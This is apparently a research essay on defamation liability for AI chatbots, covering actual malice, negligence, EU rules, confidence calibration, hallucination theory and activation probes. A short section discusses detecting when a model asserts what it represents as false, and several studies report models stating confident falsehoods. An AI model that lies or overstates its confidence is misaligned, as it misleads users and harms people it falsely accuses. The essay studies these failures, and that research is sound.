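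A developer that measures error rates for narrower categories gets closer to knowing whether a particular statement is false. Suppose 60% of fraud accusations are false, rising to 80% when the person appears in fewer than ten documents, and to 95% when a search also finds no supporting source. If the developer's software puts a new answer in the last category, the developer has a strong specific reason to believe that answer is false. This meets the definition of instance-level knowledge, even though the reason is a statistic.

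However, narrower categories contain fewer audited examples. If staff find that nine out of ten accusations in a small group are false, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The developer may also know from a report that accusations of this kind are usually false, but have no software that sorts new answers into categories. A court could then ask why it let the system keep making such accusations.

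### Actual malice in design decisions

Like Walters, Musser and colleagues rejected OpenAI's argument that a public figure must identify an individual at the company who had actual malice. They suggested looking for actual malice in the decisions of people who design or monitor the system. One of their examples is a researcher who trained a model on posts from 4chan, a website notorious for extreme content, and used it to generate 15,000 posts there in 2022. A developer who chooses 4chan as training data knowing that it is full of damaging lies about Hillary Clinton could have actual malice toward her before the model writes anything.

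The problem with this approach is that actual malice concerns a particular statement at the time of publication, and a design decision may come months earlier. If accepting some risk to public figures were enough, every developer would have actual malice toward every senator. The brief partly meets this objection by requiring that OpenAI knew of a "particularized risk" to Walters's reputation. But any risk of defaming him, however small, could fit that description. A better test would be whether the people responsible knew that the design made statements of this kind probably false. Someone who imitates 4chan's stories about Clinton might well know that, but someone who releases a general chatbot with a 2% error rate would not.

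*Defamation by AI* (2026) proposes "redistributed actual malice", which divides responsibility among the parties. Developers would face greater liability once they receive notice of specific false outputs, companies that deploy a model would face a negligence standard that depends on the context, and users would face the traditional test, adapted to the known risk of hallucination. This preserves the role of notice, but it gives less protection to the first person defamed in a category of output where the developer knows the error rate is 60%. It may also be hard to apply when one company both develops and deploys the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

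### Ayres and Balkin's case for objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that asking whether a language model acted with actual malice makes no sense, because it has no intentions. They would drop that test in AI cases and hold the people and companies behind the model to objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Where a human speaker is liable only for knowing or reckless falsehood, those who design and run the AI would be liable for failing to take reasonable care. A developer would have to choose training data carefully, test for defamatory output, install filters and keep updating them, and warnings would not excuse a careless design.

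In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court adopted a subjective test, requiring proof of the speaker's own state of mind, because people who fear punishment may also avoid lawful speech. *New York Times v. Sullivan* protects critics of officials for much the same reason. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that this reason doesn't apply to an AI program, which has no political liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They add that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with a machine.

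In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh predicts that developers who fear juries will keep their systems from saying some things about real people, including true things. OpenAI can afford lawyers and occasional damages, but a new competitor may be unable to get insurance. He also points out that a reporter can take extra care over a story about a private person, while an AI may not reliably tell private people from public figures. A developer might then soften its answers about public figures to avoid being sued by private people. Current models could probably classify most names correctly, although Walters's case shows that the boundary is hard to draw.

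Ayres and Balkin also consider readers' rights, and answer that courts don't excuse a deliberate libel because somebody wanted to read it. That is true, but it doesn't show that readers have no interest in protection for honest mistakes. Their proposal would also let a senator win against a chatbot company for carelessness while losing against a newspaper that was equally careless with the same sentence. Their argument is much stronger for private plaintiffs, who generally already need to prove only negligence. In those cases, the proposal mainly changes what courts examine, from how a journalist investigated a story to how a company designed and tested its product.

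### The First Amendment objection

Strict liability would make even a careful developer pay damages. It has some appeal when the victim never used the chatbot, but *Gertz* rules it out for publishers and broadcasters, at least when the subject is of public concern. Volokh thinks strict liability may be constitutionally possible for purely private matters, although, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, almost all states require negligence there too.

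Whether *Gertz* protects AI developers depends partly on whether a chatbot's answers count as speech under the First Amendment. Salib (2024) argues that they don't, because nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a model writes something that neither its developer nor its user has thought of. A federal judge, Anne Conway, leaned cautiously the same way in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by a mother who alleges that a chatbot caused her son's suicide. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), which criticises the decision. Volokh argues instead that chatbot output deserves as much protection as the output of the *New York Times*.

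Salib's point about authorship is plausible, but the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, and people use chatbots to learn about politics and public officials. This is a good reason to keep some fault requirement even if no human authored the answer, but not to reject negligence, which *Gertz* accepted for false statements about private people even when the speaker was a human journalist.

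Opponents of product liability often cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. As the MTSU Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* recounts, two people relied on a book to identify edible mushrooms, became severely ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, fearing that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. But those readers were suing over bad advice, whereas defamation law already holds people responsible for false statements that damage someone's reputation. *Winter* is therefore a weak objection to using alternative designs as evidence of negligence in a defamation case, though it is a better objection to a separate product claim that avoids the limits of defamation law.

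The law professor Nina Brown has proposed a product liability approach, partly because developers will almost never have the intent that defamation law requires. Margot Kaminski, reviewing Brown's article for the online law journal Jotwell, doubts that the approach would survive the Supreme Court's emphasis on state of mind in *Counterman*, though she thinks the Court's reasoning leaves some room for it. Letting public figures recover by relabelling defamation claims as product claims would make *Sullivan* pointless, so courts have good reason to resist it.

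### Duty and proof of harm

A negligence claim also fails if the defendant owed the victim no duty of care. The law professor Jane Bambauer examines this requirement mostly in cases where AI output leads to physical injury. Courts could compare a chatbot to a book, a stranger, a professional adviser or, in her words, "wandering precocious children" whose parents should supervise them. In *Negligent AI Speech*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, she concludes that existing duty rules could be too broad, too narrow or both, depending on the analogy. *Negligent AI Speech*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, quotes her advice that courts start by treating AI output like Google search results or mass media.

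Her doubts have less force in defamation. A newspaper can be liable for carelessly calling a shopkeeper a thief even if it has no special relationship with him, so the comparison with mass media helps the victim. The comparison with search results, which would help the developer, fits less well because a search engine lists pages other people wrote, while an AI system writes the accusation itself.

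John Goldberg, the Harvard tort expert, agrees with most of Volokh's analysis but worries that developers will face too little liability. In a review for Jotwell, he says a private person who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot would have a strong claim. Someone who learns only that a chatbot makes a false accusation, and can't find out who has seen it, would struggle to prove causation and damages even if the company was careless. He also expected the technology industry to seek immunity from Congress, as it did with Section 230. Volokh's worry about expensive lawsuits is a real objection to making claims easier, since companies pay for their defence even when they win. But if most victims can't prove who read the falsehood, the damages developers pay will fall well short of the harm.

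*Inevitable Errors* (Lidsky and Daves, 2025) proposes a remedy for part of this problem. Developers would have to keep search records for a limited time, so that victims could show who had asked about them, and warn users about hallucinations. In return, the law would treat compliant developers as distributors of information. Keeping records would help plaintiffs considerably, although it would reduce users' privacy. The concession to developers is harder to justify, because a developer that kept its records and displayed its warnings would have the same protection as a bookseller and might escape liability for omitting an inexpensive check on fraud accusations.

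### European rules that don't depend on knowledge

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive imposes liability without fault and expressly covers software, including AI. EU countries must apply it to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. However, the directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or to data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover harm to reputation, or the loss of a job by itself.

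A false accusation might cause a psychological illness, but the claimant would also have to overcome the directive's introductory text, under which information is not a product. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that printing harmful health advice about applying grated horseradish to the skin did not make a newspaper a defective product. A claimant could argue that a chatbot's answer is different because it shows how the software itself behaves, but courts have yet to settle this.

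EU data protection law is more useful. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A breach doesn't require anyone to have known that a particular statement was false. The privacy group noyb has relied on this principle in a complaint against OpenAI. AI Standard of Care's *AI Defamation* reports that noyb wants regulators to order the company to delete defamatory outputs and adjust its models. In 2024 a taskforce of European data protection authorities said that warning users about ChatGPT's errors wasn't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

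Fault still affects the consequences of a breach. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that regulators can impose fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. It also held that an organisation can avoid paying compensation by proving it wasn't at fault, which puts that burden on the developer instead of the victim. Because the accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps to correct errors, a regulator may have to weigh the cost of a filter against the harm it would prevent, much as an American court would under Hand's formula.

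## Calibrated confidence for each output

Even an error rate for a narrow category applies to the category as a whole, not to individual statements. If 60% of a system's fraud accusations are false, staff can't use that figure to tell which of two accusations is more likely to be true. A confidence score estimates the probability that a single output is true. A developer whose software computes a score for each statement could withhold the doubtful ones and release the rest. Whether a low score also legally counts as knowledge that a statement is false is a separate question, which matters only if the scores are reliable.

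### Calibration and resolution

A set of scores is calibrated if, among outputs given confidence p, a share p are true:

Pr(true | confidence = p) = p, for every p that the system uses.

The idea of calibrated confidence comes from weather forecasting. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1982 that it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and that the same should hold for every other probability (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

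Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose the service makes 1,000,000 statements a day, 20,000 of them false, and System A gives every statement 98% confidence. System A is perfectly calibrated, since 98% of the statements are true. But its scores reflect only the overall error rate, so they give the developer no reason to doubt one statement more than another.

System B gives 980,000 statements 99.5% confidence and the other 20,000 statements 24.5%. It is also calibrated, so 4,900 statements in the large group are false and 15,100 in the small one. The total is still 20,000 falsehoods, but most are now in the small group, where any given statement is more likely false than true. The developer would stop about three-quarters of the day's falsehoods by withholding that group, and would lose only 4,900 true statements.

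The Brier score measures this improvement. For each statement, take the confidence p, subtract 1 if the statement is true or 0 if it is false, and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all statements, and lower is better. For the two systems it is

A: 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196

B: 0.98 × (0.995 × 0.005) + 0.02 × (0.245 × 0.755) ≈ 0.0086.

The second line is shorter because a calibrated group with confidence p has an average squared error of p(1 − p).

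System B does better because it has resolution, which is how far a set of scores separates true outputs from false ones, as opposed to repeating the average rate. To calculate it, take the share of true statements in each group, subtract the overall share, square the difference, and average over all statements. System A has only one group, so its resolution is zero. For System B it is

0.98 × (0.995 − 0.98)² + 0.02 × (0.245 − 0.98)² ≈ 0.0110.

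If the scores are calibrated, the Brier score is System A's 0.0196 minus the resolution, which again gives 0.0086. Miscalibration would raise the Brier score. A system that gave every true statement 100% and every false one 0% would have a Brier score of zero.

Many studies report a different measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. System A has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and System B has 0.875. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an overconfident model can still do well on it.

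### Four ways to obtain a score

The method that takes the least computation multiplies the token probabilities the software already produces, usually adjusting for length. The result depends on the wording. If a fact can be expressed in many ways, each has a low probability, while a common misconception may have a high one. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried this on 500 trivia questions with seven small models and got AUROCs between 0.575 and 0.761.

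Training a model for conversation also makes its token probabilities less reliable. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, a measure called expected calibration error. Conversational training and the chat format together raised calibration error by about 16 percentage points on average, even though the models answered more questions correctly.

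Another method is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. This needs no access to the model's calculations, so outsiders can do it too. But the percentage is also generated text, and it may reflect how people usually talk about certainty. It also depends on how the question is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to rate fixed answers using differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Changing the wording moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold. If a developer withheld every answer rated below 80%, whether it withheld some of them would therefore depend on the prompt's wording.

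The developer can instead show the model its finished answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method, known as P(True), in 2022. It measures confidence in the answer's content rather than its wording, but the same model produces and evaluates the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models assigned higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the confidence measure. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence without retraining.

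Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024, measures how far a model's answers disagree in meaning. The software asks the same question several times and groups together answers that imply each other. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Suppose that of ten answers about a businessman's criminal record, six report a fraud conviction, two report tax evasion and two report no convictions. Then the entropy H is about 0.95. If all ten report fraud, even in different words, H is zero. H isn't a probability, so the developer would have to check past answers at each level of entropy to learn how often they were true. Generating the repeated answers also costs money, which matters for a service that makes a million statements a day.

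### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy does not detect an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If a model has confused two men with nearly the same name, all ten answers may describe the wrong man's conviction.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how much this matters. They used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to generate 15 extra answers to each science or trivia question. They separated errors that appeared every time from those that varied, and measured how well each method distinguished each kind from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and question sets.

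| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was the best of these methods at detecting errors that varied between answers, but it was usually the worst at detecting repeated errors. On repeated errors it can do worse than a coin toss, because the wrong answers all agree while the model words some correct answers in ways that seem to differ in meaning. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations did better on repeated errors, though they were also less accurate on these than on errors that varied.

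Making models larger may not solve the problem. In model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that the number of errors that varied fell sharply with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors could therefore make up a larger share of a model's errors as it improves. Meyer and colleagues also found some repeated errors in newer models. They drew three extra answers to each trivia question, and all three matched the original wrong answer for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

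Different models often make different mistakes, so developers can also check one model's answers against another's. Of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently, the larger Llama 3.1 70B also made only 9.6% consistently. Asking a second model is therefore likely to expose some mistakes that repeatedly asking the first would not. It would help less if both models had learned the same false story from the web.

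### Why calibrated models can hallucinate

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even if its training data contain none. They later extended the argument with two colleagues. *Nature* published the latest version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Calibration in this theory is a property of the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text, not of confidence scores attached to claims.

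The proof turns the model into a true-or-false classifier. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible false ones. The classifier accepts any text to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Test it on a mixture that is half valid training text and half randomly chosen errors, and let m be the share it misclassifies. When the model generates text, its error rate is then at least

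2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution. Training pushes δ towards zero because, if there were a gap, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down would improve its predictions.

Suppose somebody's birthday isn't in the training data. The model can't tell the right date from the other 364, so m is close to one half. The second term is tiny because there are so many wrong dates. A calibrated model that has to name a date will therefore almost always name a wrong one.

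Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays people might ask about probably don't appear at all. They conclude that a model right after this training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which come to about one percentage point for a calibrated model with a billion training examples. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training data repeat them constantly. They are more likely to get a local businessman's career wrong, because it may appear only once, like a birthday mentioned in a single obituary.

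The theorem covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues note that a database of answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it responded to every other question with "I don't know". OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, since models can abstain. So a developer can't use the theorem to show that its finished chatbot had to accuse anybody. A chatbot that declines to guess birthdays would violate calibration in the theorem's sense, but it could still attach well-calibrated confidence scores to the claims it does make.

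### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train models to decline more often, but popular tests discourage it because they don't penalise wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, guessing pays only when the probability of being right is above

t = L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 75% with a penalty of three points and 90% with a penalty of nine. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

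They also showed how a useful safety measure can look like a failure. Four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. In a second run, each model wrote two answers, judged whether they were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. The published scores imply these results:

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
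|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but the versions without the check would still rank higher on accuracy. The remaining wrong answers were probably mostly errors the models made twice.

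Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. When they did this, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Without the check, all four models were so overconfident that they scored below zero at penalties of three or nine points, and would have done better by declining every question.

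### How well leading models estimate their own accuracy

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2025 and earlier for their confidence on six sets of questions. They fixed their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. On average the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap was largest on hard questions. When predicting someone's age at death to within a year, for example, the models gave 34% confidence on average, but the true probability was under 10%. On easy science and reading questions, most of them were underconfident. A developer therefore can't correct both errors by lowering every score by the same amount.

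ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for *ConfidenceBench*, using 200 private multiple-choice questions. These covered physical reasoning, arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of somebody who guesses at random among four options and gives 25% confidence each time.

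The study treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy and resolution. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had imitated System A and given every answer 82.7% confidence, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. It scored 0.103, so its confidence must have usefully separated right answers from wrong ones. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105. The same calculation gives a baseline of 0.208 for the volunteer, so the volunteer was better than the model at recognising which answers were wrong.

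OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much less resolution in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions by searching for evidence. It gave about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. In the harder version of the test, where the evidence was buried, it gave at least 90% confidence to 118 of its 123 scored answers, and 22 of those were wrong. Four of the other five were also wrong, so confidence below 90% was a good sign of an error, but flagging those answers would have caught only four of the 26 errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence scores more widely and was close to calibrated in the easier version.

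A developer can correct overconfidence without learning anything about individual answers. If answers scored at 98% turn out to be right 82% of the time, its software can display 82% instead. This conversion calibrates the scores on average, but it never improves their resolution, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer's claim that its scores are "well calibrated" should therefore carry little weight with a court by itself.

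Other results are more encouraging. On 99 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash just by asking for confidence along with each answer. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested much harder material. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach, then give each one a probability of success before trying to solve it. Across the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the AUROC was 0.714, which is well above chance but leaves many mistakes in the ranking.

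### Long answers

Most of these tests use short answers, but a chatbot's reply about a person may contain dozens of claims. If a reply makes 20 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be true, the probability that all are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A score of 67% for the whole reply may be perfectly calibrated, but the developer needs a score for each claim to know which sentence to check.

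Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to break their answers into claims and attach a confidence to each, so that they could leave out the doubtful ones. The training improved the accuracy of claims in generated biographies by up to 39.9% over competing methods, and it raised AUROC by 16% on another test of long answers. Developers can therefore train models to give better confidence estimates for individual claims.

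There is little evidence on whether today's leading models do this well without such training, partly because checking every claim is expensive. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short questions, but tested only two small open models on biographies because of the cost. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) covers up to 20 models on long scientific answers. It describes token-level scores as the most commonly deployed kind, although their reliability in models trained for conversation is poorly understood.

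Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for claims that it contradicted. The difference is in the right direction, but a developer that withheld only claims with confidence below 50% would probably have published most of the false ones. Only five claims in total were false, so the averages could easily change in a larger study.

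The researchers found those five claims by having Claude Sonnet 5 compare every claim with the person's Wikipedia article, then checking by hand the 20 it marked as contradicted. Fifteen of those labels were wrong, so the automatic judge's precision was 25%, even though it had the relevant article. A developer that measured calibration using such labels would count many true statements as confident errors, and could distrust its scores for the wrong reason.

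### Little-known people

A system can be calibrated across all its statements and still be badly miscalibrated on a small group of them. System B gives 99.5% confidence to 980,000 statements, of which 4,900 are false. Those 4,900 could include all 300 of the day's false fraud accusations. If the 200 true accusations were also among the 980,000, every fraud accusation would carry 99.5% confidence although only 40% were true, and nobody could tell from the overall figures.

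The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models made more errors on less popular subjects, but their confidence didn't fall in proportion. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found the same pattern for products. The share of a Claude model's recommendations that were in the catalogue fell from 50% when the target items were popular on Amazon to 40% when they were obscure, but its average confidence hardly changed. Withholding the low-confidence recommendations left a set no more reliable than the original.

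In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation. They asked six older models who directed films, who performed songs, and where basketball players were born. Wrong answers were often more famous than the right ones, and for films and songs the models tended to be more confident in a wrong answer if it was popular or often mentioned alongside the film or song. Many of the basketball players were little known, and GPT-3.5 repeatedly gave the same few cities as their birthplaces, so only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. Its confidence fell somewhat for less famous players, which suggests that the scores were too high but still of some use.

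It's reasonable to infer that accusations against little-known people have the same problem, but none of these studies tested this on the current leading models. The usual biography tests can't show whether it's true, because they check claims against Wikipedia, where most people have no article. A developer that hand-checks a sample of accusations to measure their error rate could also compare the results with the accusations' confidence scores.

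A developer could also add information that the model's confidence leaves out. Ni and colleagues combined the models' confidence with measures of how well known the subject and the answer were and how often the two appeared together. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 77% to 25%, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Their data came from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, which would be of little use for a local businessman. But a developer could look for him in its own training data and in search results before trusting a high score.

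## Probes that read truthfulness from a model's internal states

In Tan and colleagues' tests, the classifiers that did better than confidence scores on repeated errors used the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes to produce its next token. Researchers call a small classifier of this kind a probe. A developer can use probes on its own models because it has access to their activations, but a chatbot's users normally don't have that access.

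### How a probe produces a score

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The list has 4,096 entries in some fairly small models and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments. Call one such list h. To build a probe for falsehood, a developer would:

1. Collect statements that someone has reliably labelled true or false.
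2. Run the model on each statement and record h at a chosen layer, usually for the last token or as an average over all the tokens.
3. Choose weights w, one for each entry in h, and a constant b, so that the score below is near 1 for the false statements and near 0 for the true ones.
4. Score a new statement by recording its h and applying the same w and b.

The score is

σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

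The product w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight. The probe adds b to this sum, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If h had only two entries, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights 2 and 1 and b = −0.4, the total would be 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.5 and the score would be about 0.82.

For step 3, researchers usually use logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights under which the labels are most probable. The resulting probe will use anything in h that separates the true statements from the false ones. If the false statements in the training set were longer than the true ones, the probe might mostly measure length. Calculating the score takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces h anyway.

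### Early truth probes

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published a way to read truth from a model's activations without any labelled statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, instead assembled 6,084 sentences labelled true or false, about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a small neural network, slightly more complicated than the linear probe above, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. It labelled 71% of the sentences correctly using activations from the model OPT-6.7b, and 83% using those from LLaMA2-7b. Guessing would get about half right, and asking OPT directly did little better.

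Those sentences came from the researchers' own lists. When OPT wrote 245 factual sentences itself, the probe's accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Adjusting the cut-off raised it to 71% at best. A chatbot's developer needs to check sentences that the model itself writes.

A model could write a sentence and also contain information that the sentence is false because, as Azaria and Mitchell explain, it commits to one token at a time. In one of their examples, a model had written that Tiztoutine is an African town "located in the republic of". The town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so no correct ending was left and the model wrote "Niger".

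### Lies, errors and guesses

The title of that paper refers to lying, but most hallucinations are probably not lies. A probe might track whether a statement is false, whether the model represents it as false, or whether the model is uncertain about it. These properties can occur separately, as in the following typical cases.

| Output | False | Model represents it as false | Model is uncertain |
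|---|---|---|---|
| A model plays a conspiracy theorist and denies the Moon landings | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model guesses a stranger's birthday wrongly | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model guesses a stranger's birthday correctly | No | No | Yes |
| A model has confused two men and gives one of them the other's conviction | Yes | No | No |

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) defines lying so that only the first output is a lie. A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. "Belief" here describes a pattern in the model's outputs and doesn't require anything like human conviction.

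Some errors fall between lying and ignorance. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidate answers to questions about scientists, and separately asked for the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. In about 61% of its wrong choices, one version of Claude had answered both separate questions correctly. The model could produce the relevant facts but didn't use them. Calling this lying would be misleading, since nothing had pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

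When a chatbot defames someone, the falsehood harms them whatever the model represents internally. A probe that detects only lies, or only uncertainty, would miss the confused conviction in the last row.

### Invented names and dates in long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that probes can find ordinary errors. Its probes score every token as a model writes, to detect invented names, dates, places and citations. The researchers had five open models write long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people and court cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information.

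These labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors. The researchers also labelled details as hallucinated when there was too little information to check them. A true detail about a local businessman would be labelled hallucinated if no website confirmed it, so a probe trained on these labels might partly detect how obscure a detail is.

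The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B. The middle column shows the share of the invented details each method caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones.

| Method | AUROC, long answers | Inventions caught, long answers | AUROC, trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
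| Probe with changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The last method adds small trainable components to the model's layers. It detects more errors but can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty to keep those changes small. Both kinds of probe did about as well on medical questions, which weren't in their training data. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so a good result on trivia is only limited evidence that a probe will work on a chatbot's essays.

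Obeso and colleagues say their method isn't designed to catch errors that wrongly connect real details. Bing's summary of Jeffery Battle contained this kind of error, because it attributed another man's real prison sentence to him. The researchers also say the probes aren't reliable enough for commercial use. When they made a model stop and decline to answer whenever a probe's score passed a threshold, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

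### Probes compared with confidence scores

Later studies differ on whether probes beat the confidence scores a developer could get more easily. Roy and colleagues used 500 trivia questions and found that token probability did better than a probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, token probability had an AUROC of 0.75 and the probe had 0.67. But 500 examples are few for training a probe, and they looked only at the first five token positions of each answer.

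*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Its probes scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, a standard test, where methods that compare repeated answers did no better than chance. But a simple measure of how the model's first block spreads its attention over the text scored between 0.87 and 0.94 on the same test. The model has done little processing by that point, so the true and false answers probably differ in some superficial way, which makes the probes' score less impressive. On TruthfulQA, which the study calls the hardest of its four tests, the probes scored between 0.90 and 0.93.

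Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared probes with confidence scores on the errors that confidence scores tend to miss. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions that required calculations from company filings, then answered each question eight more times. When all eight repetitions matched the first answer, that answer was wrong 15% to 23% of the time. Among these consistent answers, probes separated the wrong from the correct with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best confidence scores reached 0.55 to 0.63. If staff could review a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers, choosing them with the probe would find 45% of all its errors, compared with 37% using the model's own true-or-false assessment and 20% choosing at random.

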